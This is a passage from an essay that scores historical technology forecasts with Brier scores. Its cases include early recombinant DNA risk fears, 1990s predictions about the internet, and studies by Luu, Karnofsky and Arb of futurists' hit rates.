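A forecast can be wrong but reasonable given the evidence available. Grace found that scientists disagree about whether this was true of the early fears about recombinant DNA. In 2000 Berg said that scientists had overestimated the risks but had no data to go on. He told Grace that many colleagues now disagree. She knew of no strong evidence of a near disaster, and of no strong argument for safety that people should have seen in advance. Because most of the relevant scientists had thought the worry deserved action, she tentatively sided with them.

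This seems about right for the scientists of 1973 but too generous to those of 1975. Davis's argument had reached Berg before Asilomar. At the conference, the British bacteriologists Ephraim Anderson and William Smith presented experiments showing that K-12 rarely passed its plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group's report included calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. Many participants were biochemists who knew little about infectious disease. When Anderson asked the members of one panel which of them had handled germs that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience.

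However, knowledge of infectious disease did not always make people calm. Falkow had medical training and was among the more cautious. Some of the reassurance also rested on the mistaken belief that the weakened strains would starve outside the laboratory because they lacked genes for making certain nutrients. Decades later, the Harvard geneticist George Church and his colleagues found that these strains could survive on what leaks out of ordinary *E. coli* when it breaks open, and ordinary *E. coli* is plentiful in guts and sewers.

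### A poor forecast can support a good policy

The agnostic's score of 0.25 doesn't show that the moratorium was a mistake, because a precaution can be justified even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose an epidemic would do 1,000 times as much damage as delaying the research, and precautions would halve the chance of one. Precautions are then justified whenever that chance is above 0.2%, so someone who put it at 1% should have supported them, but not someone who put it at 1 in 100 million. The FAS report argued that even 1 in 100 million might not be remote enough, because the public cares far more about one huge catastrophe than about many small accidents with the same expected toll.

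Watson said in an interview with Web of Stories that the delay made scientists wait two years to do ordinary recombinant work and four years to work on cancer viruses. Some of the postponed experiments could have shown how dangerous the work was, so the delay may also have kept researchers from learning sooner that the danger was small.

The benefits of the precautions are harder to measure. Grace notes that the value of containment depends on the kind of harm. If a germ escapes about once a month and causes a stomach ache, halving the number of escapes halves the harm. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the same precaution delays the disaster by about a month. Some benefits did not depend on the danger being real. Biochemists had been sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth and pouring gallons of live bacteria down the drain, and they learned from the guidelines to stop. Berg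 and Singer also credit the scientists' caution with winning public trust and avoiding restrictive laws.

I think the best feature of the rules was that the NIH could loosen them as evidence came in. This limited the harm from overestimating the risk. It would have helped much less if the scientists had underestimated the risk, because nobody can recall a germ that has already spread.

### The promised benefits

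Berg and Singer write that scientists at the time of Asilomar expected important products soon. The products took longer because genes were harder to manipulate than people had thought, but they multiplied from the mid-1980s. The forecasters were right about usefulness and too optimistic about dates, which is a much better record than that of the people who forecast cheap nuclear electricity. The table compares some of their predictions about recombinant DNA with what happened. It includes the Ashby report, which a British government working party wrote.

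| Forecast | Wording | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bacteria that make human insulin (Sinsheimer, in FAS, 1976) | "very probable" in time | Human trials in 1980, US approval in 1982 |
| Bacteria that make growth hormone (same) | "very probable" in time | US approval in 1985 |
| Bacteria that make clotting factor VIII (same) | "very probable" in time | US approval in 1992, but made in hamster cells |
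| Vaccines from the coat proteins of viruses (FAS, 1976) | "might" | Hepatitis B vaccine in 1986, made in yeast |
| Crops that take nitrogen from the air (Ashby report, 1975) | "might" | No such wheat, rice or maize on sale |
| Cures for some genetic diseases (Ashby report, 1975) | "not inconceivable" | First approved US trial in 1990, first US approval for an inherited disease in 2017 |

Insulin was the easiest benefit to forecast because the protein is small, doctors already used it, and its main American manufacturer, Eli Lilly, sent someone to Asilomar. If Sinsheimer's "very probable" means 85%, his Brier score for insulin is 0.02. Sinsheimer was thus one of the better forecasters of benefits, though he was also nearly sure of ecological disturbance.

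The anonymous group that called the danger negligible had relied partly on the claim that *E. coli* would probably fail to read animal genes correctly. The FAS report said this would also undermine much of the technology's promise, because bacteria that can't read animal genes can't make insulin. Both points turned out to be partly right. Most genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so an animal gene that enters a bacterium by accident usually does nothing. Within about two years of the report, however, researchers had built versions of human genes that bacteria could read, which suggests that an obstacle that protects against accidents may not stop someone deliberately trying to overcome it.

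Nitrogen-fixing cereals would have saved farmers the cost of fertiliser, and Berg remembered them as one of the dreams of 1975. Half a century later, some farmers treat maize with gene-edited bacteria that supply part of its nitrogen, but maize still can't fix nitrogen itself. If the Ashby report's "might" meant 37%, its forecast scores 0.14. The report's estimate for gene therapy was too low. If "not inconceivable" meant about 20%, that forecast scores 0.64, because doctors can now treat several inherited diseases with gene therapy. But the low estimate would still have seemed wise in 1995, when Berg and Singer wrote that new therapies for genetic diseases were "woefully lacking".

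The Ashby report made the most valuable forecast, which was also among the least specific. It expected the greatest benefit, "though unpredictable", to be a rapid advance in understanding how genes work. Berg and Singer came to the same conclusion twenty years later, after recombinant DNA had shown that a single gene can have several functions and that cancer arises from damaged genes. They also wrote that very few people at Asilomar had foreseen how widely the technology would spread, including to anthropology and forensic science. The conference's organisers had asked speakers to play down the benefits, so it was unlikely to produce such forecasts. Later enthusiasm was no more precise. Time quoted the *Economist* calling biotechnology "one of the biggest industrial opportunities of the late 20th century", which is too vague to mark right or wrong.

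### Deliberate misuse

The verdict that recombinant DNA was safe applies only to accidents. The organisers of Asilomar left weapons off the agenda, partly because they felt they had no control over them. One working group still wrote that military use was "perhaps the greatest potential for biohazards" and called for a treaty to ban it. The FAS report warned that a biological threat might "before long" rival that of nuclear weapons.

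That comparison has not proved accurate so far, but the underlying worry was sound. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA to try to make germs more infectious and more resistant to drugs and vaccines. Baltimore told Grace that natural germs are still the more promising weapons because they have already been tested in nature. Church thought intentional release was what people at Asilomar should have worried about. He said designing something malicious that would survive in the wild doesn't take much thought, but added that almost any change makes an organism less fit.

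Davis's argument is less reassuring about weapons. Davis explained why random combinations tend to die out, but a weapon designer can choose useful combinations and test them, and a germ can kill people without outcompeting its natural relatives for long. Rutherford's argument had a similar limit, since it was correct for protons but did not cover neutrons.

At Asilomar in February 2025, scientists marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference discussed biological weapons and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical cells made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Two months earlier, 38 scientists had argued in *Science* that nobody should build such cells, because the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them. Ordinary combinations of genes have arisen naturally for billions of years, but no mirror cell is known to have done so.

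## What the internet would do to business, politics and daily life

The internet attracted confident forecasts from both enthusiasts and skeptics, many of whom knew it well. Within twelve months in 1995 and 1996, an astronomer who had been online for two decades dismissed internet shopping, the co-inventor of a leading networking technology predicted that the internet would soon collapse, and a lyricist for the Grateful Dead told governments that they had no power over it. Each made several claims, which need to be judged separately.

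### Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman

*Newsweek* published a column by the astronomer Clifford Stoll, headlined "The Internet? Bah!", on 27 February 1995, according to The 1995 Blog (2015). The column, reprinted in The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*, mixed forecasts with complaints about the internet as it was then.

| What Stoll wrote | What happened | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That we'll "soon buy books and newspapers straight over the Internet. Uh, sure." | Amazon opened that July, and online sales are now about a sixth of American retail | Wrong |
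| "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" | American newspapers have lost more than half their circulation, largely to the internet | Mostly wrong |
| "no CD-ROM can take the place of a competent teacher" | Schools still depend on teachers, and most pupils learned less when lessons moved online in 2020 | Right so far |
| "no computer network will change the way government works" | People file taxes and claim benefits online, but government is not clearly more democratic | Wrong as worded |
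| The internet is "a wasteland of unfiltered data" | Search engines and Wikipedia now filter much of it, but false information is still common | Half right |
| Everyone can speak, so few listen, and users face harassment and anonymous threats | They still do | Right |

Stoll's first four claims are forecasts. If he was 95% sure of each and only the one about teachers came true, his average Brier score is 0.68. If we also count his claim about government as correct, because he was answering people who expected the internet to make government more democratic, his score is 0.45. Both are worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving each claim a 50% chance. But one of the promises he mocked, that stores would become obsolete, was also wrong.

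Stoll has since admitted his mistake and says he now reminds himself that he might be wrong. The Hustle says he predicted that the internet would die after 1996, but his column contains no such prediction.

Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, the standard way of wiring nearby computers together, wrote in *InfoWorld* on 4 December 1995 that the internet "will soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". He gave eleven reasons, several of which Elon University has collected. He argued that customers paid a flat rate, so providers could not afford the capacity that growth required, that security breaches would drive businesses away, and that investors would add up their losses in January and fail to find "greater fools" to cover them. Investors instead poured money into the internet for four more years and paid for more cable than anyone could use.

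Metcalfe publicly ate the column in April 1997. In *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997), he explained that he had been waiting for a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours. In the worst outage of 1996, at the internet provider AOL, they lost 118 million. If he had been 99% sure of a collapse, his Brier score would be 0.98.

He also wrote "I stand by my story" and that "we were lucky". He cannot claim that his warning prevented the collapse, because he complained in the same message that internet providers still were not cooperating as he had urged. He later told the South China Morning Post, in *Ethernet pioneer admits to gigalapse*, that he had predicted the internet would "slow down and break down occasionally", a much safer forecast than the one he had published.

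In June 1998, when tens of millions of Americans were already online, the economist Paul Krugman predicted in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998) that the growth of the internet would "slow drastically" because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He added that by 2005 or so, it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's".

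Krugman's claim about the internet's growth was wrong. His claim about its effect on the economy has some defenders, including BloombergQuint, in *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet*. American output per hour grew by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by roughly half that over the following decade, so the internet did not produce a lasting boom by this measure. But Krugman had named 2005, when the boom had only just ended. He had also predicted that productivity would fall sharply in 1998, which it didn't. He conceded that he had been wrong to doubt the productivity boom ("I was wrong, OK?", quoted in Econlib, 2014).

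He had a sensible reason to distrust enthusiasts. He had checked a list of innovations that the futurist Herman Kahn called "very likely" in 1967 and found that only about a third had arrived by 1998. But by his own count, most of the successes were in information processing, the field that includes the internet.

Krugman's later account of his forecast shows why such explanations deserve little weight. According to Snopes, he told a reporter in 2013 that the line came from a playful magazine piece written as if in 2098. When other writers traced it to the 1998 column, he said that he could not remember writing it, that he had been trying to be provocative, and that he "got it wrong".

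### The promises

J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, both psychologists by training, described much of the modern internet before it existed. They worked at different times for the Pentagon research agency that built the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET. *The Computer as a Communication Device* (Licklider and Taylor, 1968) opens with the forecast that in a few years people would "communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face". They expected networks of people who shared interests rather than a location, with encyclopedias, investment advice and event listings online. Each user would have an "OLIVER", a program that knew its owner's friends and priorities and handled minor business. Companies began selling software of roughly that kind in the 2020s.

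Their predictions about costs were the most accurate. Processing and storage had been halving in price every two years or less, so they calculated that an hour of processing, then $5, would cost under 65 cents in six years. Prices kept falling in this way for decades. They also warned that the price of transmitting data was falling too slowly.

Their forecasts about people's habits were right in direction but very early. They wrote that "you will not send a letter or a telegram", yet the number of first-class letters in the United States did not peak until 2001. They said people would seldom travel purely on business, but companies still send people on such trips. Licklider says in the Computer History Museum's *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (2015) that he had not known how much faster a group can develop a vision than build the system.

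"The Computer as a Communication Device" predicted without qualification that life "will be happier for the on-line individual", which nobody has been able to confirm. Its forecast for society was conditional: the effect would be good or bad depending mainly on whether being online was a privilege or a right, because a network for the few would widen intellectual inequality. That was a reasonable worry, since about 3.6 billion people were still offline in 2019.

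John Perry Barlow, the lyricist, was far less cautious about politics. He published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) on 8 February 1996, the day President Clinton signed a law restricting indecency online. He told governments "You have no sovereignty where we gather" and said they had no methods of enforcement worth fearing. Besides making the moral claim that they had no right to rule the internet, he forecast that the barriers China, Russia, Singapore and four other countries were putting up might hold for "a small time, but they will not work".

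Thirty years later, China still blocks much of the foreign internet. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reports that observers documented 213 deliberate internet shutdowns in 33 countries in 2019. The American indecency rules did fail, but only because the Supreme Court, itself part of the government, struck them down in 1997. Scored as a prediction made with 95% confidence, Barlow's forecast gets 0.90.

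Barlow was stating a common view in a dramatic way. One contributor to a collection from USIP, the US Institute of Peace, put the erosion of national sovereignty first on a list of points about which commentators largely agreed. The journalist Frances Cairncross called her 1997 book *The Death of Distance*. Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Lab, made the same sort of claim in many forms, and the differences between them matter for scoring:

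- "Distance is irrelevant", he wrote in 1995, when predicting that charges for calls by the minute and the mile would collapse. For the price of a call this was close to true, but jobs and house prices still depend heavily on place.
- "The nation-state may go away" has a "may" and no date, so nobody can mark it wrong.
- "Copyright law will disintegrate" was wrong.
- By 2005, Americans would spend more time on the internet than watching network television, and video on demand would have replaced cassette rentals. The direction was right, but Netflix only began streaming in 2007.
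- Worldwide access would bring "global understanding and peace", he said in *Being Global* (Negroponte). It has not.

By 2013 he was calling nationalism "the biggest disease on the planet", according to the Long Now Foundation (2013), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the internet was curing it.

### Why adoption was easier to forecast than its effects

On a visit to China in January 1999, Negroponte predicted that the country would have 10 million internet users by the end of 2000. He also said it would have to adopt a "healthy disrespect for authority" to become a digital society (Lombardo, *In China, Net Guru Praises "Disrespect for Authority"*, 1999). China had about 22 million users at the end of 2000, more than twice his forecast, and has more than a billion now. He was wrong about disrespect for authority, because the country went online while its government kept tight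 control of what people read.

People who expected the internet to spread and carry trade were right, though they often expected it too soon, and people who said it would not were wrong. On politics and society, some confident predictions on both sides were wrong. Barlow thought governments could not control the internet, and Stoll thought it would not change how government works.

A likely reason is that adoption depended largely on costs, which had been falling steadily for decades, so forecasters could extrapolate them. Political effects depended on how governments would respond once they saw the threat. Barlow assumed they would keep using the clumsy methods of 1996, but they hired engineers and pressured companies.

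The internet succeeded, so everyone who predicted its success looks wise. This makes the first half of the pattern weaker than it looks, for the same reason that quotations about atomic energy could not show whether experts' denials are usually wrong. Virtual reality is a useful check because it had similar enthusiasts and falling costs. It has not become part of most people's daily lives, and forecasters who expected it to by 2020 were wrong.

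### The Elon and Pew collections

Elon University's database holds more than 4,200 statements about the future of the internet, made by about 1,000 people from 1990 to 1995. Janna Quitney Anderson and 65 students compiled it in 2003. They listed 200 prominent internet figures, searched books, newspapers and magazines for those names, and recorded every prediction they came across, from nearly 500 publications. This sample is fairer than a list of famous blunders, but it is not random, because it covers people whom the media quoted. Elon University also notes that Negroponte and Bill Gates are over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions.

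The compilers did not mark the statements right or wrong because, they said, it was too soon to judge most of them. The collection therefore has no overall accuracy rate and doesn't show whether confident or guarded forecasts did better. Someone could now score a random sample, since most of the predicted dates have passed.

The expert surveys that Elon University runs with the Pew Research Center are closer to a test of accuracy. The first, in 2004, put 24 questions to technology specialists and drew about 1,200 responses, according to a newspaper report reposted in *Internet Predictions Database* (umedamochio, 2005). Four of the twelve surveys conducted by 2020 asked about life in 2020, and Vogels and colleagues revisited eight topics from those four. The experts were volunteers, so their answers represent only their own views. The marks in the last column are this report's readings of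 the evidence that Vogels and colleagues give, not their own scores.

| Scenario for 2020 | Asked in | Larger group | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using the internet has made people more intelligent | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | Unsettled |
| Governments, firms and other institutions are much more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 72% agreed | Unsettled |
| English is so indispensable online that it displaces some languages | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | Larger group mostly right |
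| People are much more tolerant, largely because of the internet | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | Larger group right |
| Anyone anywhere can get mobile service at extremely low cost | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Nearly right on coverage, wrong on cost |
| Professionals have willingly merged work and private time | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | Right on merging, doubtful on "willingly" |
| Virtual reality makes most people more productive, and addicts many | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Wrong |
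| Most well-equipped users spend part of each day in augmented or virtual worlds | 2007–08 | 55% agreed | Wrong |
| Technology firms face penalties if they help autocrats to block protesters | 2011 | 51% agreed | Wrong |

The experts agreed most strongly on the two claims that are hardest to check. "More intelligent" and "more responsive" have no standard measure, so a large majority could endorse them without much risk of being proved wrong. On the other seven scenarios the experts were almost evenly split. If we treat the share who agreed as a probability, those seven score between 0.18 and 0.32 whether or not they came true, so the experts as a group were nearly undecided. This reading is crude, because everyone in a 56% majority could have been certain.

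The scenarios also combined several claims, as the mobile forecast did with reach and price. By 2020 about 93% of the world's people lived within range of a 3G signal or better, but the average price of a gigabyte of data was $75.20 in Zimbabwe and 88 cents in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Vogels and colleagues call the merging of work and home "indisputably true", citing the pandemic. But the scenario also said that workers had given up the boundary willingly and were better off, and people whose offices had closed did not choose to give it up.

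Some experts predicted the internet's social effects very accurately. In 2005–06 David Clark, one of the internet's designers, wrote that English would be the common language but that many users would use only their local one. In 2007–08 the digital strategist Christine Boese wrote that the technology was producing "greater polarization of extremes". Both later said they had been confident. Vogels and colleagues chose several of their interviewees because their predictions had been right, so although these cases show that such forecasts can succeed, they can't be used to estimate how often.

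The futurist Jamais Cascio and the writer Nicholas Carr debated the internet's effect on the mind, and Cascio argued that it would sharpen people's thinking. In 2020 Cascio said he had "entirely missed" its effect on emotion, because he and other futurists had taken "mind" to mean intelligence.

### Guarded forecasts of the same years

Careful writers in the 1990s had less influence than enthusiasts. According to *The Dynamics of Policy in a Networked World*, public debate followed the enthusiasts' broad pictures because serious research is slow.

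Some early predictions about the internet sounded cautious but were hard to get wrong. *Myths of the Global Information Village*, published in Foreign Policy in 1997, said that people with web access would for a long time be "only a fraction" of humanity, which would have been true whether the share was 5% or 95%. The article also said that a network through which all humankind could share knowledge would probably never exist. That prediction was easier to prove wrong, and it looks doubtful now that nearly everyone lives within reach of a mobile signal.

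*Electronic Communities* (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1996) offered a better kind of hedge. It defined measures of "balkanization", the splitting of people into separate groups, and modeled when better search and filtering would cause it. Communities would fragment if people used the new tools to spend more time on special interests and screen out everyone else, but would mix if people used them to look beyond their usual interests and contacts. The paper described the mechanism behind the later debate about online echo chambers years before social media existed.

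Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's forecast is hard to fault because it allowed for either outcome. If we read "might balkanize" as a 37% chance, its Brier score is 0.40 if the internet has divided people and 0.14 if it has not. Researchers still disagree about how much it has. Boese's confident forecast would score better in the first case and much worse in the second. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson also gave their readers something to watch for, which a Brier score does not measure.

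Around 2000, Levine, an American scholar of civic life, made a guarded forecast that can be checked. He argued that helping people find volunteer work faster online was "unlikely to raise" participation by much, because they lacked a connection to their communities rather than information. He thought the same of voting from home, because he didn't believe inconvenience kept people from the polls.

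Later evidence supports Levine. About 27% of Americans volunteered through an organisation in 2002 and about 28% in 2023. Estonia has let people vote online in parliamentary elections since 2007, and by 2023 more than half of voters did so. Turnout was 58% in 2003 and 63.5% in 2023. If "unlikely" meant 20%, his forecast about volunteering scores 0.04. He did better than Barlow or Negroponte partly because he asked what was stopping people from taking part and whether the internet would remove that obstacle.

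### What detailed knowledge was worth

In 1995 Bill Gates wrote a memo to Microsoft staff about the coming "Internet tidal wave". The memo was not especially early, since the web was already about five years old. But the software engineer Dan Luu, who compared the records of well-known forecasters, thinks very highly of the predictions made by Gates, his colleague Nathan Myhrvold and other early Microsoft leaders. Luu found their dates too vague to score, but saw "uncanny accuracy" in how they described the future and which technologies they thought would matter most. The professional futurists he could grade got 10% or less of their predictions right.

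Luu attributes the difference to detailed knowledge. Microsoft's leaders understood the technology, argued about it with others who did, and constantly received information about the industry. The futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially.

This is suggestive but weak evidence on its own. Luu found the futurists on an existing list but chose the accurate forecasters from memory, and he warns that this may have introduced biases. Microsoft could also make some of its predictions come true by building the products itself.

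Metcalfe doesn't fit Luu's explanation well, since few people knew more about computer networks. A contributor to the Interesting People mailing list argued that neither Metcalfe nor Stoll was a practising engineer by 1995, and that Metcalfe's great invention was more than a decade old. This argument has some merit. Stoll's book of that year barely covered the web, according to *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (WJC, 2018), and he still found it easier to send a fax than an email. But it is easy to decide afterwards that someone who was wrong was not a real expert.

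A narrower version of Luu's point holds up better. People building the technology had good reason to be confident about what it would eventually do, but not about when. Clark told Vogels and colleagues that engineers had video running over the internet in the mid-1980s and were sure it would work as a product once the network had enough capacity. That took about twenty years. In 1995, Negroponte expected video on demand to replace rentals by 2005, while another forecaster, quoted by The 1995 Blog, said it "will remain a dream".

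## Counting hits and misses in large collections of old forecasts

The famous forecasts about flight, atomic energy and the internet are a poor guide to how well people forecast in general, because people remember them for being strikingly right or wrong. If a futurist gets 20 of 500 predictions right, supporters can cite only the successes and critics only the failures. It is fairer to score every forecast on a long list by rules set beforehand. Several people have done this, and the hit rates they found range from 3% to 76%.

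| Forecasts | Number marked | Who marked them | Share right | Did the count use the forecasters' confidence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Innovations "very likely" by 2000, listed in 1967 | 100 | Eight technologists and futurists | about 45% | No, but the authors roughly stated it |
| Technology forecasts looking 11 years or more ahead | part of a set of 300 | Defence consultants | 14% | No |
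| Forecasts looking 10 years or more ahead, from 16 reports | 435 | The same consultants | 35% | No |
| Military technology in 2020, mostly from the 1990s | 81 | Ten US Army scientists | 76% | No |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 59 | Dan Luu | 7% | No |
| Michio Kaku, physicist, 1997 | about half of one book | Dan Luu | 3% | No |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist, 1998 | one book | Dan Luu | 10% | No |
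| Steve Yegge, software engineer, 2004 | 9 | Dan Luu | 50% | No |
| Isaac Asimov, science-fiction writer | 52 | Arb Research | 44% | No |
| Arthur C. Clarke, science-fiction writer | 277 | Arb Research | 47% | No |
| Robert Heinlein, science-fiction writer | 60 | Arb Research | 32% | No |

### A hundred "very likely" innovations

The 1967 list comes from *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Krugman checked the same list in 1998 and judged about a third of its forecasts correct. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

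Kahn and Wiener said they would probably endorse "about 90-95 per cent" of the 100 items on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, took this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of them to come true. He found support in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the items on the first list above 83%.

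With 45 items right, a forecaster who gave every item 92.5% has a Brier score of 0.47, far worse than the agnostic's 0.25. At 83%, the score is 0.39. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener meant as little as 65%, but the score is still 0.29. Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser applies this disclaimer to the book's broad scenarios rather than to the list, which seems right, since calling an item "very likely" is a forecast.

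A confident sceptic would have done badly too. Someone 92.5% sure that each innovation would fail to arrive would have scored 0.39.

Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but less than about half in every other field. At 92.5% confidence, an 80% hit rate scores 0.18, so in that field Kahn and Wiener's confident forecasts scored better than agnosticism would have. Albright attributes the difference to the steady improvement and falling prices of computers and communication equipment, which were already under way in 1967 and gave forecasters a trend to extend.

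The panel rated only the first list. Rating the 25 even-money bets the same way would show how accurate the two authors were when they were confident and when they hedged.

### How the marking rules change the result

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used forecasts that consultants had collected for the US Defense Department. It counted a forecast as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, in either direction. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones.

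Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts alone. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from reports by bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and RAND, an American research institute. The team could determine the outcomes of 435, of which 152 (35%) had succeeded. Technology forecasts alone had a 37% success rate, so the wider range of subjects doesn't explain why the result is so much better than 14%. The choice of documents may explain it. In two NASA reports, 34 of 65 forecasts succeeded, compared with 11 of 61 in a 1964 RAND report based on expert opinion.

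Mullins found that forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often (36%) as ten-year forecasts (34%). But the 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so the long-range forecasts could have had much larger errors and still succeeded about as often.

Mullins also compared the forecasts with random guesses, but the result depends heavily on the assumed time period. He estimated that a guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that events fall at random within a 59-year period. With a 100-year period, the figure would be about 12%. Muehlhauser, who paid for the study, does not find the random-guess baselines in either study convincing.

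Mullins concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing, but tested statistically only whether any method did clearly worse than guessing. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, below the baseline. Nearly all the forecasts in that group came from one RAND report, so the low success rate may reflect that report more than experts in general.

The highest rate in the table, 76%, came from an easier standard. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took their forecasts from five sources, including a magazine article and an adventure novel. They counted a forecast as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested and qualified a working system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. The 76% therefore measures how often the technologies proved possible, not how many armies bought them or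 how they affected warfare. Kott and Perconti also report a rate of 89%, which counts a forecast as correct if researchers were still making progress in the direction it predicted.

Some failures were guaranteed because their list also contains forecasts that contradict each other. One source expected lasers and electromagnetic guns on aircraft, and another expected neither. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 87% accuracy, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%. That matches Albright's result, and Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

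### Why Luu and Karnofsky disagree

Ray Kurzweil forecasts accelerating progress in almost every technology, and estimates of his accuracy range from 3% to 86%. The 86% comes from his associate Peter Diamandis, who counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found 4 of its 59 predictions correct.

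Two projects in which volunteers marked predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 fall between these extremes. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports that about half of the predictions for 2009 were marked true or weakly true, while those for 2019 were marked false or weakly false almost three times as often as true or weakly true. The share of 2019 predictions counted as "true" also depends on how the marks are combined. Luu notes that 12% of all the individual marks were "true", but only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average mark that rounds to "true".

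Luu called the futurists' record poor, but Karnofsky, who then co-led the foundation Open Philanthropy, called it fine. Karnofsky relied mainly on a study he had commissioned from Arb Research, a consultancy. Arb searched about a third of the nonfiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein for predictions and hired contractors to help score them. Leech (2022) judged the three writers' record not great but not terrible in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*.

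Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of people. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and added others from memory, including Yegge. Many on Wikipedia's list had made their names by promising a transformed world. Karnofsky wanted people who were famous for something other than accurate predictions, so he chose the "Big Three" of science fiction without checking their records. One reader objected that this choice may still favor accurate predictors, because writers whose imagined futures soon look ridiculous are less likely to become classics. Another noted that Asimov was already a well-known futurist, so choosing him was not like picking a clever person at random.

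Luu also marked more strictly. He took predictions as written, so he marked Kurzweil's claim that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books as wrong, since only the book-sized ones came true. He did not score predictions that something "may" happen, and he counted near misses as wrong. Arb left ambiguous cases and near misses out of its percentages. Counting them all as wrong would lower Asimov from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40% and Heinlein from 32% to 28%. Those rates are still several times Kurzweil's 7%, so this difference in marking explains only a small part of the gap.

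The difficulty of the claims probably explains more. Kurzweil made dated predictions of sweeping changes within ten or twenty years. Arb's percentages cover predictions for 30 years ahead or more, and most of those had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the average for the same author. If a technology arrives fifteen years late, a dated forecast is wrong, but an undated one may still count as correct. Some things Kurzweil expected by 2019, such as computers that make their own art and music, arrived within a few years of his deadline.

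Arb tried to measure difficulty by rating each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 hardest predictions right, which fits Karnofsky's low opinion of him. But Clarke did better on his hardest predictions (14 of 24) than on his predictions as a whole, which suggests that the ratings are rough or the samples are too small. Luu adds that a bold forecaster shouldn't get credit for boldness when the hits are dull. For example, one of Kurzweil's four hits was that there would be no global economic collapse.

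Luu was using the record to look for forecasting methods that work, while Karnofsky was using it to answer people who think long-range forecasting is hopeless. For Karnofsky's purpose, a hit rate near 50% on claims that weren't obvious is good enough. He also had a stake in the answer, because he was defending his own long-range forecasts about AI. Luu accuses him of rounding up at each step. That seems fair about Karnofsky's word "fine", but Luu's own figures don't show that all long-range forecasting is hopeless, because they come mainly from people who promised a great deal very soon.

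Karnofsky expects modern forecasts to do better because more work goes into them. The record provides little support for this. Kahn and Wiener's book drew on five years of research at their institute, but its list of predictions did only about as well as Asimov's casual remarks. This is weak evidence against Karnofsky, because the two sets of predictions may differ in difficulty.

### Disputes over Arb's markings

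Arb offered to pay readers for every error they found, and several challenged its marks in the comments on Karnofsky's essay. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, and a reader objected that the first satellite flew only eight years later. The person who collected the data replied that the passage was about an elderly aunt living on the Moon, so Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people. The reader found the original text and agreed that it suggested this.

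The same reader successfully challenged Arb's decision to mark as correct Heinlein's prediction that one giant radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. The data collector agreed that this was a mistake and changed the mark to "ambiguous", although the reader thought the prediction was a complete miss. Luu found other generous marks. Arb had counted as correct a passage in which the author only asked a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport.

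Changing one mark moves Asimov's or Heinlein's percentage by about two points and Clarke's by less than half a point. The three writers' combined percentage would fall to Dixon's 10% only if about 130 of the 171 predictions that Arb marked right were wrong. The challenges fall far short of that number, but they show that two careful readers can disagree about what a prediction meant even when both have the whole text.

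### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

After looking for studies of this kind, Muehlhauser concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. He gave seven reasons:

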